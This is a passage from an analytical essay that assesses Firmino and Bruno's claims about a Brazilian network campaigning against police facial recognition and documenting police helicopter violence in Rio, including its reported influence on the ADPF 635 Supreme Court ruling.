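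The figures describe police officers, not cameras, so they can't support the argument alone. Firmino and Bruno also call the technology itself racist, citing research by Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who tested commercial face-analysis software. But the programs she studied guess a person's gender, which is a different task from matching a passer-by to a list of wanted people. A stronger argument doesn't depend on error rates. If police already stop and arrest black people far more often, a list of suspects will contain a disproportionate number of them, and even a perfectly accurate camera will send officers after the people on it.

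By 2022 politicians had begun or presented bills for a ban in three cities (Curitiba, Recife and Rio de Janeiro) and two states (Paraná and Rio de Janeiro). The network hoped eventually to write the ban into federal law, which would override city and state laws. There is no good evidence that any of the five places had passed its bill by 2026. Firmino and Bruno credit lawyers and politicians with drafting the bills and don't describe their own part in the work.

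The project with the strongest claim to influence is *Territories of Exception*, a report documenting how police in Rio used military helicopters as platforms for shooting into crowded favelas. The researchers published it on a digital platform that maps accounts of rights violations, and it won several awards for investigative journalism. Firmino and Bruno say that many local organisations took part, but don't name them. They credit the picture beside their account of the project to MediaLab.UFRJ, which suggests that the lab was involved. It is unclear how much of the research the lab did, or whether Bruno worked on the report herself.

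Firmino and Bruno write that the report, "together with other civil actions", influenced the Supreme Court's decision to prohibit police operations in favelas during the pandemic. The ruling, in a case known as ADPF 635, did allow operations in exceptional cases. According to Rezende and Ghiringhelli's *As operações policiais no Estado dominado pelo poder paralelo* (2022), the Brazilian Socialist Party brought the case to have the court recognise that Rio's security policy violated basic rights, and to make the state government draw up a plan to reduce killings by police.

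The court had plenty of other evidence. During the federal government's takeover of security in Rio in 2018, Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, reported that human rights groups, public defenders and prosecutors had condemned the use of armoured helicopters. Residents were posting videos of the helicopters flying low and firing over densely populated areas. The article also reported a 34% rise in killings by police between February and May of that year.

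The report may well have added to this pressure. But the claim that it influenced the court comes only from two leaders of the network behind it, and they don't point to any passage in the ruling or in the parties' submissions that cites it.
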